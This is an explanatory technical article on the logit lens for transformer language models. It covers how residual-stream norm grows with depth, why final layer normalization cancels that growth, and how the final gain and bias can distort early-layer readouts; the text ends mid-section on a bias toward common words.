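# Residual-stream norm growth and final layer normalization in logit-lens readouts of early layers

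## How an unfinished internal state is read as words

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. Most language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers and, after the last layer, convert the result into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies that conversion early, to the vector of numbers after, say, layer 5 or layer 20, and lists the resulting words. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced it for OpenAI's GPT-2. It needs no extra training because it reuses parts the model already has. Its readouts from early layers are often poor, but the early vectors differ from the final one in length as well as content, so a poor readout can have more than one cause. Telling the causes apart requires knowing each step between the vector and the words.

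### The running sum

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Its largest version has 48 layers and represents each token position by a vector of 1,600 numbers, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The vector starts as the token's embedding, h_0, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer then computes an update from the current vector and adds it on:

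h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the state after ℓ layers, and F_ℓ stands for everything the next layer computes. That includes an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward sublayer, which works on each position separately. Writing the recursion out gives the last state as one long sum:

h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_{L−1}(h_{L−1})

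Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They note that whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Every early state is therefore a partial sum of the final state, which is why it makes sense to read early states with components built for the final one. Some recent designs replace this plain sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) contrasts ordinary addition, which gives every update a fixed coefficient of one, with attention residuals, which learn the coefficients, and hyper-connections, which run several streams side by side.

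### Where the normalization sits

Deep networks train badly when the size of their internal vectors drifts, so transformers contain normalization layers that bring a vector to a standard size. The original transformer applied one after every addition, to the stream itself. In a pre-norm transformer each sublayer normalizes only the input it takes from the stream and leaves the stream alone. For a single sublayer F the two arrangements are:

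post-norm: h_new = Norm(h + F(h))

pre-norm: h_new = h + F(Norm(h))

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed why the second arrangement is attractive. Their post-norm translation model needed a warm-up stage, in which training begins with very small steps. With the warm-up it scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and without it only 8.45. Pre-norm models reached comparable results with no warm-up at all. Pre-norm has since become the "de facto standard", in the words of *SiameseNorm* (2026), which also names the cost: nothing resets the size of the stream, so it can grow with depth. For that reason a pre-norm model has one more normalization layer after the last update, the final normalization. (In the recursion above, F_ℓ includes the normalization that each sublayer applies to its own input.)

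Two formulas are in common use. LayerNorm comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. For a vector x with d coordinates, it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of those coordinates, and then

μ = (1/d) Σ x_i, σ = √[(1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)²]

LayerNorm(x)_i = γ_i · (x_i − μ)/σ + β_i

The gain γ and the bias β each hold one learned number per coordinate. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input, whereas the model works out μ and σ afresh for every vector. Implementations also add a tiny constant to σ² so that the division never fails; *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as an example. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler version, RMSNorm, that skips the mean:

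RMS(x) = √[(1/d) Σ x_i²]

RMSNorm(x)_i = γ_i · x_i / RMS(x)

For the vector (3, −1, 1, 1), with every gain at 1 and every bias at 0, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 1, and divides by √2, which gives (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). RMSNorm divides by √3 and gives (1.73, −0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Both results have norm 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. Multiplying the input by 10 changes neither result, because the divisor is also multiplied by 10.

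For any state size d, the rescaled vector has length √d before gain and bias act. That length is 40 for the largest GPT-2 and 64 for Llama-2-7B, whose states have 4,096 coordinates. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) explain in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that subtracting the mean removes the part of a vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, five with LayerNorm (GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and two Pythia models) and two Llama models with RMSNorm. On average, the states had almost no component along that direction even before normalization. In trained models, then, the choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm changes the rescaled vector less than the toy example suggests.

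### From a state to a list of words

The unembedding W_U is a matrix with one row of d numbers per vocabulary token. The model takes the dot product of each row with the normalized final state, and the result is that token's logit, an unbounded score. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

z = W_U · Norm_final(h_L)

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

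The logit lens puts an earlier state in the place of h_L:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm_final(h_ℓ))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from the running sum. The model's actual logits are W_U · Norm_final(h_ℓ + all remaining updates), and the lens sets the remaining updates to zero. A readout at layer 20 of a 48-layer model is thus the output the model would give if its last 28 layers added nothing. Researchers keep the final normalization because training fitted the unembedding to its output, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) notes. Training never fitted either component to an intermediate state, and *The Latin Substrate* (2026) gives this as the reason early readouts can be poorly calibrated. That study examined how models choose between scripts and used only the last ten layers.

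A readout is also incomplete. Later updates may displace the top token at layer 10, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a likely token (*PatchLens*, 2026).

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and drew a grid, with token positions along one axis and layers along the other. Each cell held the top token of that readout, and its colour gave the token's logit. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Next came shallow candidates, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones, although some positions skipped a phase. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top continuation was at first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" an intermediate layer put "million" on top, and the network finally settled on a comma, when the true next word was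 "billion".

A second set of plots showed the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. By the middle of the network, that token was usually among the leading candidates, and the remaining layers mostly reordered them. There were exceptions, such as a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The second "plasma" reached the top rank only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from the earlier phrase.

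This evidence comes from a few passages in one model, judged by eye. Later work found the method much less reliable on other models, such as GPT-Neo. The original plots also differ from the formula above because they use states that the post describes as taken after layer normalization but "before the learned point-wise transformation", which apparently means without the gain and bias. A commenter pointed to a paper on BERT, an earlier Google model, that had described essentially the same technique a few months before.

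W_U can read an early state only if that state uses roughly the same coordinate system as the final one. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but have every layer first rotate the vector in some arbitrary way, and W_U would then produce gibberish from every state except the last. Trained models don't look like this, and nostalgebraist offered two reasons why. The first is the residual connection. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector as it was, so the coordinate system carries over by default. The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large change. Ten steps of size 0.1 incur a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while a single step of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1.

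The argument is plausible, but small changes can add up to a large one over 48 layers. It therefore gives better grounds for expecting neighbouring layers to share a basis than for expecting layer 5 to share one with layer 48, as the lens requires. The post raised a different difficulty. If change is gradual, the first layers should resemble the input token and then slowly shift towards the output, but in the plots the input almost disappeared after a single layer. An addendum softened this point because the jump was smaller when measured against the input, and some tokens, including the first "plasma", still ranked fairly high in later layers.

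### Measuring a readout

Grids of words are hard to average, so researchers reduce each readout to numbers. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C. The model's final distribution p assigns them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the readout q_ℓ at an early layer ℓ assigns them 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1 agreement | Whether q_ℓ and p have the same most probable token; over many positions, the share where they do | No (B against A) |
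| Rank of the final answer | The place of p's top token in the ordering by q_ℓ | 2 |
| Probability of the final answer | The value q_ℓ gives to p's top token | 0.30 |
| Entropy | −Σ q_ℓ(v) log q_ℓ(v), which is high when the readout is spread out | 1.07 nats |
| KL divergence | Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q_ℓ(v)], which is zero only when the two distributions are identical | 0.54 nats |

(A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The highest possible entropy for three tokens is 1.10 nats, and the final distribution here has 0.61.)

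Unlike the other measures, entropy involves no comparison with the final output, so a readout can have low entropy and still favour the wrong token. *TriLens* (2026) uses the entropy at every layer as a signal for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements). KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the final distribution first, as in the formula here, it becomes very large whenever the early readout gives almost no probability to a token that the model ends up favouring. In the GPT-2 plots, some values at the input were so far above 30 that nostalgebraist capped the colour scale at 30 to keep the other differences visible.

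Multiplying every logit in a readout by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the tokens, so top-1 agreement and rank stay the same, but the probability, entropy and KL divergence all change. Two studies of the same model can therefore find that its prediction settles at quite different depths because one uses rank and the other uses KL divergence.

### Four possible causes of a poor early readout

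By most of these measures, readouts resemble the final output only in the last part of many networks, a pattern called late alignment. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the usual course as going from "diffuse early predictions to sharp final outputs". Late alignment could arise in several ways, so it does not by itself show that the model's prediction is unformed until those last layers.

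An early layer's readout could differ from the model's final output for several reasons. The overall norm could matter, because early states are much shorter than late ones in many models and the length of the vector that reaches W_U affects how peaked the probabilities are. The relative size of the state's parts could also matter, because a component that later updates will outweigh may still make up most of an early state. The final normalization may fit early states poorly, because training adjusted its gain and bias only to final states. Or the early state could point in a different direction from the final one, because the layers that turn it toward the answer have not yet run.

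## How fast the residual stream grows with depth, and why

In GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model used for the first logit-lens plots, the residual stream's norm grows steadily from layer 5 to layer 41, by about 4.5% per layer. Over those 36 steps, it increases by a factor of about 4.9.

That rate is an average over dozens of prompts. GPT-4 wrote most of them to resemble GPT-2's training data, and people wrote a few. The average excludes the first token position, where the norm changes differently with depth. At the other positions, the norm climbs steeply in the first few layers and then grows by a nearly constant factor per layer, which appears as a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis.

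### How general the pattern is

The same straight stretches appear in other GPT-2 models and in Meta's OPT family. In the smallest models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small, though, the norm grows faster than exponentially, meaning that its percentage growth per layer rises with depth. The standard deviation of the coordinates in GPT-2 small goes from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the twelfth. For states whose coordinates average zero, the standard deviation is the norm divided by √d, so the two grow by the same factor. EleutherAI's models are less regular, and in some of them the norm falls in the later layers.

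The residual-stream norm also grows in newer models, at quite different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth factors per layer of 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Over the layers it analysed, the norm rose by factors of 4.3, 1.5 and 4.4, respectively. The Qwen rate can't hold for the whole network, because five or six layers at 1.326 give a factor of 4.4, and the model has 36 layers. The two GPT-2 small figures don't fit a constant rate either, because reaching 4.3 at 1.111 per layer would take about 14 layers, two more than the model has. These rates are best read as local averages. *SiameseNorm* reports "near-exponential" growth in a 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model trained on 100 billion tokens.

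*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean norm of 9.26 at layer 0 of Llama-3.2-1B and 941.86 at layer 31. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so something in that description is wrong. The numbers might belong to a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which the paper also examines, and the norm would then grow by an average factor of 1.16 per layer. As reported, the measurements support growth with depth but not a particular rate.

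### What addition alone predicts

Some growth follows from the running sum itself. Let h be a state and f the update that the next layer adds to it. Expanding the dot product of h + f with itself gives

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·f + ‖f‖²

Dividing by ‖h‖² and taking the square root gives the growth rate. Write r for the relative size of the update, ‖f‖/‖h‖, and c for the cosine of the angle between f and h. Then

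g = √(1 + 2cr + r²)

When the update is orthogonal to the state (c = 0), g = √(1 + r²), and when the two are aligned (c = 1), g = 1 + r. The norm shrinks only when the update points far enough against the state that c is below −r/2. Unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with a thousand or more dimensions, so a long run of backward updates is unlikely to arise by chance. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) conclude in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that addition has a built-in bias toward growth.

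The same growth rate can come from very different updates. An update aligned with the state needs only 4.5% of the state's norm to lengthen it by 4.5%, and it leaves the state's direction unchanged. An orthogonal update needs 30% of the state's norm to produce the same growth, and it turns the state by 17 degrees. A curve of norms therefore cannot show, by itself, how much a layer changes the state's direction.

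Addition alone does not make growth exponential either. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, 2025) consider layers that each add an independent random vector of norm 1. The cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared norm after ℓ layers is ℓ, and the norm is about √ℓ. Figliolia and Millidge also count a starting state of norm 1 and get √(1 + ℓ). The table compares that case with two others over the range for which the GPT-2 XL rate is known.

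| Updates | Norm after ℓ layers | Growth rate at layer 5 | Growth rate at layer 41 | Total growth, layers 5 to 41 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal size, orthogonal | √(1 + ℓ) | 1.095 | 1.012 | 2.6 |
| Equal size, aligned | 1 + ℓ | 1.200 | 1.024 | 7.0 |
| In fixed proportion to the state | 1.045^ℓ | 1.045 | 1.045 | 4.9 |

If all updates are the same size, the growth rate falls toward 1, because each update is added to a larger total. If the angle between the update and the state stays about the same, a constant rate above 1 requires updates that grow with the state. Liu and colleagues start from the same identity but give √(1 + r²) as the growth rate for an approximately aligned update, when it is the rate for an orthogonal one. Their conclusion that growth is exponential also depends on r staying constant across layers, which the identity does not guarantee.

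In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the feed-forward outputs grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, and the norm of the attention outputs grows at a similar rate until it falls behind at around layer 30. The growth of the residual stream also depends on the angle between each update and the stream. Adding outputs of the measured sizes as if they were uncorrelated with the stream gives far less growth than observed, while adding them as if they were perfectly aligned with it gives far more. The real updates must therefore be partly aligned with the stream, so part of each one lengthens the existing stream vector.

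The √ℓ pattern fits networks before training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters from its random starting weights. At first, the variance of its states rose roughly linearly with depth. For mean-zero states, variance is proportional to the squared norm, so the norm grew roughly as √ℓ. As training proceeded, the growth with depth became exponential, and the same happened in their models of other sizes. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, saw a similar change in a 130-million-parameter model with the Llama design. The variance in its shallow layers stayed fairly stable, but in deep layers it began to climb after about 2,000 training steps. Training thus produces the steep growth, on top of the modest growth that random updates would give anyway.

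Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that variance grows exponentially with depth, but their theory supports a weaker claim. Their lemma, which assumes that states and weights are independent and normally distributed, shows only that growth lies between linear and exponential. Its formula multiplies the variance at each layer by 1 + 1/σ, where σ is the current standard deviation, and this factor approaches 1 as σ rises. Taken literally, the formula adds about one half to σ at every layer, so the norm grows linearly and the variance quadratically. The case for exponential growth in trained models therefore rests on the measurements.

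### What makes later updates larger

Every sublayer of a pre-norm transformer normalizes its input, so it receives a vector of standard size however large the residual stream's norm has become. The growth therefore can't come from layers responding to larger inputs with proportionally larger outputs. Two explanations remain. Later layers may have weights that produce larger outputs, or some property of the state that survives normalization may grow with depth, such as the number of separate features it contains.

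A small example shows how the second could work. The inputs x = ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and y = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1) both have norm 1. The first of two neurons responds to the pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1) and the second to (−1, 0, 1, 0). With large input weights and a sigmoid activation, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, x produces outputs of about (1, 0.5) and y produces about (1, 1). The output norms are about 1.12 and 1.41, although the inputs had the same norm.

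The weights of GPT-2 XL favour the first explanation. Given the positions an attention head attends to, the product of its value and output matrices determines what it adds to the residual stream. The model has 25 heads per layer, and the norms of these products rise with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. The attention bias is negligible until the last layers. The products do not fully account for the outputs, however. Applying all 25 to a random vector and adding the results gives a norm five times larger than that of the real attention output. This calculation ignores where the heads attend, and random vectors may also represent real states poorly.

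The equivalent test for the feed-forward sublayers is to give them all random vectors of the same norm. If their outputs still grow with depth, the growth comes from the layers rather than from anything in the input. In layers 30 to 43, the outputs grow at the same rate as the real ones. They are again larger than the real ones, because random vectors activate about four times as many neurons as real states do.

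Larger weight matrices do not by themselves explain the feed-forward growth, because their norms rise much more slowly than a factor of 1.045 per layer. The neurons that contribute most to the output are those with a positive input, and their share does rise at about that rate from layer 5 to about layer 20. The share rises for random vectors too, so this rise is also a property of the weights. But it stops being exponential about ten layers before the random-input test begins to match the real growth rate. On balance, the evidence suggests that the growth is built into the weights, but the exact mechanism in the feed-forward sublayers is still unclear.

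"Weights" here includes the gains of the normalization layers, because these measurements fold each gain into the matrix that follows it. In both the OPT and GPT-Neo models, the norm grew despite a fairly strong weight-decay penalty of 0.1. However, many training programs exempt the gains from this penalty, so a larger gain can amplify a sublayer's output without increasing the penalty. Franke and colleagues think the gains likely produce much of the amplification in ordinary GPT models for the same reason.

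### Overshadowing old content instead of erasing it

One conjecture is that training favours ever larger updates because content is hard to delete from the stream. To remove a vector v, a later layer must add −v at exactly the right length, but the layer's input has been normalized, which preserves the direction of v but not its original length. If each layer instead writes new content a few percent larger, the old content shrinks relative to the rest of the stream without any precise cancellation.

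The falling norms in some EleutherAI models are evidence against a strong version of this idea. A norm can fall only if updates point partly against the existing stream, so those networks do cancel some of what earlier layers wrote. They may be able to cancel it because the stream's scale is predictable enough for the weights to encode. The first token position is consistent with this explanation. It can't attend to any other position, so its state depends only on the token there, and its norm falls late in GPT-2 XL. The conjecture can still hold as a tendency, but nobody has confirmed it by making cancellation easier and checking whether growth slows.

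A second argument does not rely on deletion. Franke and colleagues point out that after L updates of norm 1, a further layer needs an output of norm about √L to have a comparable effect on the total. Once later layers produce outputs that large, the updates are no longer equal, so the total grows faster than √L and the layers after them need still larger outputs. If every layer's output stays at the same fraction of the stream's norm and at a similar angle to the stream, the norm grows exponentially. This explains why the growth rate might be constant, but not why it is 1.045 in one model and 1.3 in part of another.

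Early growth also depends on the starting norm. In the *SiameseNorm* experiments, the embedding had a norm of about 2, so almost any first update was large by comparison. Normalizing the embedding raised its norm to about 45 and flattened the early part of the curve, but it also increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.4. Some early growth may therefore be useful to the model, or at least hard to remove without side effects.

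### Designs that limit the growth

Architecture research mostly treats norm growth as a defect, because any single layer's output becomes a smaller share of the total as the stream grows. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the Kimi team calls this dilution and proposed attention residuals as a remedy. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) states that deep layers have to produce disproportionately large outputs to preserve their influence.

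These two descriptions do not always apply together. If the norm grows by 4.5% at a layer, then by the triangle inequality that layer's attention and feed-forward outputs must have a combined norm of at least 4.5% of the state's. The late layers of GPT-2 XL meet that requirement, so their outputs grow along with the state, while the early layers' contributions shrink steadily as a share of the total. Late outputs would become negligibly small relative to the state only if its growth slowed, as it does when all updates have equal size.

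Figliolia and Millidge give two reasons why layers struggle to increase their outputs in proportion to the residual stream. Weight decay discourages the large weights this requires. Normalization also discards the norm of each token's state, so a layer can match its output to the stream's norm only on average, and the output is too large for some tokens and too small for others. Deep layers often seem dispensable. When Sun and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Llama 2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, removing many of those beyond the eighteenth had little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Small updates could explain this, but so could large updates that mostly lengthen the state, because the final normalization cancels length.

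Several designs now limit the growth. In the table, F is a sublayer, Norm is a normalization layer, and α and m are learned quantities that set the size of an update.

| Design | New state | Growth with depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-norm | h + F(Norm(h)) | Roughly exponential after training |
| LayerNorm Scaling | h + F(Norm(h)/√ℓ) | Slower; final variance near 25 instead of 175 in a small model |
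| Peri-LN | h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | Variance roughly linear |
| nGPT | Norm(h + α(Norm(F(h)) − h)) | None |
| anGPT | ν · (h + α(Norm(F(h)) − h)), with ν fixed by α | Small |
| NAG | h + αm‖h‖u, with u a unit vector orthogonal to h | g = √(1 + α²m²) |

Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the output of each normalization layer by the square root of the layer's index. Layer 16 then receives an input a quarter of the usual size and tends to add a smaller update to the residual stream. In their theory, this lowers the upper bound on variance growth from exponential to less than quadratic. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance after the last layer reached 175 with ordinary pre-norm but stayed near 25 with scaling, making the norm about 2.6 times smaller. Perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76 in that model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a one-billion-parameter model.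 An older method shrinks the initial feed-forward weights of every layer by the same factor, 1/√(2L) for a model with L layers. It did not prevent the growth, because it acts only at the start of training.

Researchers disagree about whether the gain comes from better use of deep layers. Sun and colleagues found that removing deep layers hurt performance more with LayerNorm Scaling. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examined models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and concluded that LayerNorm Scaling instead moves computation to earlier layers. Very deep networks may also need something other than a smaller norm. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared designs at up to 512 layers and found that LayerNorm Scaling and Peri-LN got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256.

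Peri-LN normalizes the output of each sublayer as well as its input, so every update has a similar variance and the total variance rises by a roughly constant amount per layer, as in the first row of the earlier table. Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes, up to 3.2 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. Peri-LN kept growth moderate throughout training and reached a lower loss than pre-norm at every size (3.11 against 3.20 for the largest). Google's Gemma 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 also normalize sublayer outputs. The norm can still grow with depth under this design, as it does in Gemma-2-2B at a rate of 1.077. The output normalization has its own gain, which training can set differently at each layer.

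The normalized transformer, nGPT, rescales the residual stream to norm 1 after every update. It also replaces addition with interpolation, moving the state a fraction α of the way toward the sublayer's output. The approximately normalized version by Franke and colleagues, anGPT, multiplies by a factor computed from α instead of measuring the norm each time. If the old state and the output are independent unit vectors, the interpolated vector has an expected squared norm of 1 − 2α + 2α². For α = 0.1 that is 0.82, so multiplying by 1.10 restores a norm of about 1. This works because the norms of high-dimensional random vectors vary little. In models with half a billion parameters, the norm rose clearly with depth in an ordinary GPT, only slightly in anGPT and not at all in nGPT. anGPT also trained up to 40% faster than the GPT baseline.

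Figliolia and Millidge store the stream's direction and norm separately. Their first attempt only multiplied each layer's output by the current norm, so that every layer would have the same relative effect. This was highly unstable because early in training the outputs pointed largely along the stream, and the aligned parts compounded into exponential growth, much as in the third row of the earlier table. The final design, NAG, removes the aligned part and adds only a controlled orthogonal step. With α set to 1/√ℓ at the start of training, the norm initially grows as √(1 + ℓ), as it does with equal orthogonal updates. In an 18-layer model, the final norm was about 120 times smaller than in the baseline, and training loss was lower at all five depths they tried.

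### How far back later layers depend on earlier ones

If the stream keeps growing, anything written early becomes a smaller part of it. Suppose the stream has norm 100 at the first layer, and the feed-forward sublayer there writes a vector of norm 5. If the stream's norm grows by a factor of 1.05 per layer, it reaches 432 after 30 more layers. The early vector is still present in full, but its norm has dropped from 5% of the stream's to 1.2%. Later layers might then depend mostly on recent outputs.

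One can test this by having each sublayer read only the sum of the last k layers' outputs instead of the full residual stream. The smallest k that leaves the model's behaviour essentially unchanged is its effective layer horizon. GPT-2 small seems too shallow to have one. In GPT-2 XL, the loss starts near 9 when k is very small and falls smoothly toward the normal 3.14 as k increases, most steeply between k = 10 and k = 25.

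A built-in bias makes the curve hard to interpret, although it is consistent with older outputs mattering less. A horizon of k = 25 doesn't affect the first 25 layers, because they have no older outputs to lose. As k increases, truncation therefore affects fewer layers, and the loss would improve even if old and recent outputs mattered equally. Enforcing every horizon only from layer 20 onward would remove the bias for horizons up to 20, but it would leave the first 20 layers unexamined.

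Norm growth alone would also make an output's relative size decline more gradually than the word "horizon" suggests. If the norm grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer, an output keeps 64% of its relative size after 10 layers and 33% after 25. In GPT-2 XL, outputs from 10 layers earlier are therefore still a substantial part of the stream, and the high loss at short horizons indicates that later layers use them.

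## What the final normalization does to an early state

The norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41. This growth has no direct effect on a standard logit-lens readout because the final normalization divides it out. However, the normalization's gain and bias are suited to final states, so they can distort an early readout.

### Why overall norm drops out

Take a state x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and multiply it by a positive number a. The mean becomes aμ, and each coordinate's deviation from the mean becomes a(x_i − μ). The standard deviation is then √[(1/d) Σ a²(x_i − μ)²] = aσ, so LayerNorm's rescaled coordinate is

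(a·x_i − a·μ)/(a·σ) = (x_i − μ)/σ

This is the same value as before. For RMSNorm, a also cancels because RMS(ax) = a·RMS(x). The gain and bias then act on the same vector, so the logits are the same.

The proof covers only changes that scale the whole state. When a layer adds a vector, it usually increases the state's norm and changes its direction. Normalization removes the increase in norm but keeps the change in direction. Norm growth can therefore still affect the readout indirectly, by changing the relative sizes of parts of the state.

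Nothing after the normalization can recover the lost norm, because LayerNorm divides each vector by a different number, and one fixed gain and bias can't undo that. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with batch normalization, an older method that uses the same mean and standard deviation for every input, so a learned gain and bias could undo it. Across the models they tested, normalization layers reduced the spread of norms between tokens by a factor of 10 to 100.

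### The small constant in the divisor

The small constant in the divisor, ε, makes the cancellation slightly inexact. The Llama code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and the software that runs them, adds ε to the mean square before taking the root. Each coordinate is therefore divided by √(RMS(x)² + ε), and the rescaled vector is shorter than it should be by a factor of

1/√(1 + ε/RMS(x)²)

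Norm affects the readout through this factor only when RMS(x)² is small enough to be comparable with ε. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, a paper about how models forget their prompts, Xiang (2026) measured how small the inputs to normalization layers get. The paper's proof requires those inputs to stay away from zero. The table gives the smallest scale found in three trained models (RMS for Qwen, standard deviation for Pythia) and the resulting loss of length for two common values of ε.

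| Model and place | Smallest scale | Its square | Loss if ε = 10⁻⁶ | Loss if ε = 10⁻⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, between attention and feed-forward in the first layer | 0.012 | 0.00014 | 0.35% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer inputs | 0.105 | 0.011 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Pythia-160m, layer inputs | 0.24 | 0.058 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Pythia-1b, layer inputs | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.0002% | 0.002% |

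Even at the extreme scale of 0.012, an ε of 10⁻⁶ has little effect. The square of 0.012 is 144 times ε, so the logits would be 0.35% too small and the tokens would stay in the same order. The scale would have to fall to about 0.001 for the same ε to shorten the vector by 29%. The value of 0.012 also comes from the middle of the first layer, so it does not arise when the lens is applied only after complete layers.

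These are minima over the sequences Xiang measured, with up to 1,024 tokens after the prompt, and other text could produce smaller ones. They also leave out the token embeddings, which come closest to zero, so ε can affect a readout of h_0 the most. Past h_0, ε is too small to explain anything about early readouts.

### Gains that suit final states

Suppose a model has three coordinates and three tokens, A, B and C, and each token's logit is the matching coordinate of the normalized state. Suppose also that the first coordinate of final states is usually very large, and that the model has learned a final gain of (0.5, 1, 1), which halves that coordinate. The next table shows the result of applying RMSNorm to a final state and an early one.

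| State | Gain | Rescaled state | Logits | Top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final, (12, 4, 2) | Final, (0.5, 1, 1) | (1.62, 0.54, 0.27) | (0.81, 0.54, 0.27) | A |
| Early, (3, 2, 1) | Final, (0.5, 1, 1) | (1.39, 0.93, 0.46) | (0.69, 0.93, 0.46) | B |
| Early, (3, 2, 1) | Next layer's, (1, 1, 1) | (1.39, 0.93, 0.46) | (1.39, 0.93, 0.46) | A |

The final gain halves the first coordinate of both states. In the final state, that coordinate is so large that A still ranks first. In the early state, it is only moderately larger than the second coordinate, so halving it makes B rank first. The gain also rotates the early state by about 19 degrees, which uniform rescaling cannot do.

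Real normalization layers also rotate vectors. Gupta and colleagues found a substantial angle between states and their normalized versions at the first normalization of every layer. The states had almost no mean component to remove, so gain and bias must cause most of this rotation. The coordinates of early and final states also differ in the way the example requires. Belrose and colleagues compared layers using the covariance matrices of their states, which describe how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The matrices were less similar for layers farther apart, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those of the layers just before it.

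It is less obvious that B is the wrong reading. Multiplying coordinates by the gain and then applying the unembedding is the same as applying a single matrix:

W_U · (γ ⊙ x̂) = (W_U · diag(γ)) · x̂

Here x̂ is the rescaled state, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and diag(γ) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The model never uses W_U without γ, so the combined matrix is what maps directions to tokens. Gain mismatch is therefore part of a larger problem, which is that early states may not use the coordinates this matrix requires. Leaving out the gain would not solve that problem, and the readout would then use a matrix that the model does not use to compute its own output.

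This is a good reason to keep the model's own final normalization, as most studies do. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies it to looped transformers, which run the same stack of layers several times, and reads the last layer's state after each pass. The mismatch may be smaller there, because every state comes from the layer that usually precedes the final normalization.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) describe a different choice, normalizing each state with the "corresponding" normalization layer. This most naturally means the one belonging to the sublayer that processes the state next. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word, and applied the lens before every attention and feed-forward sublayer to measure how far the probability of the model's eventual answer exceeded that of the correct count.

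Training fitted the sublayer's gain to states at that depth, and applying it gives the vector the sublayer actually receives. But the unembedding was trained on the output of the final gain, so using the sublayer's gain only moves the mismatch from one component to another. The gain also changes from one readout to the next, so a jump between two readouts may come from the gains rather than the states. The switch to the final gain comes right after the last feed-forward sublayer, which is one of the components Datta and colleagues identify as suppressing the correct count. However, in addition to the lens, they used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one prompt's run into another's and measures the change in the model's actual output.

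The two choices also give the same result if each normalization layer's gain is folded into the matrix that follows it, which TransformerLens, the software library they used, can do. Every normalization layer then only rescales its input, and the unembedding already contains the final gain.

### A bias toward common words

In a LayerNorm model, the logits of any readout have two parts:

z = W_U · (γ ⊙ x̂) + W_U · β

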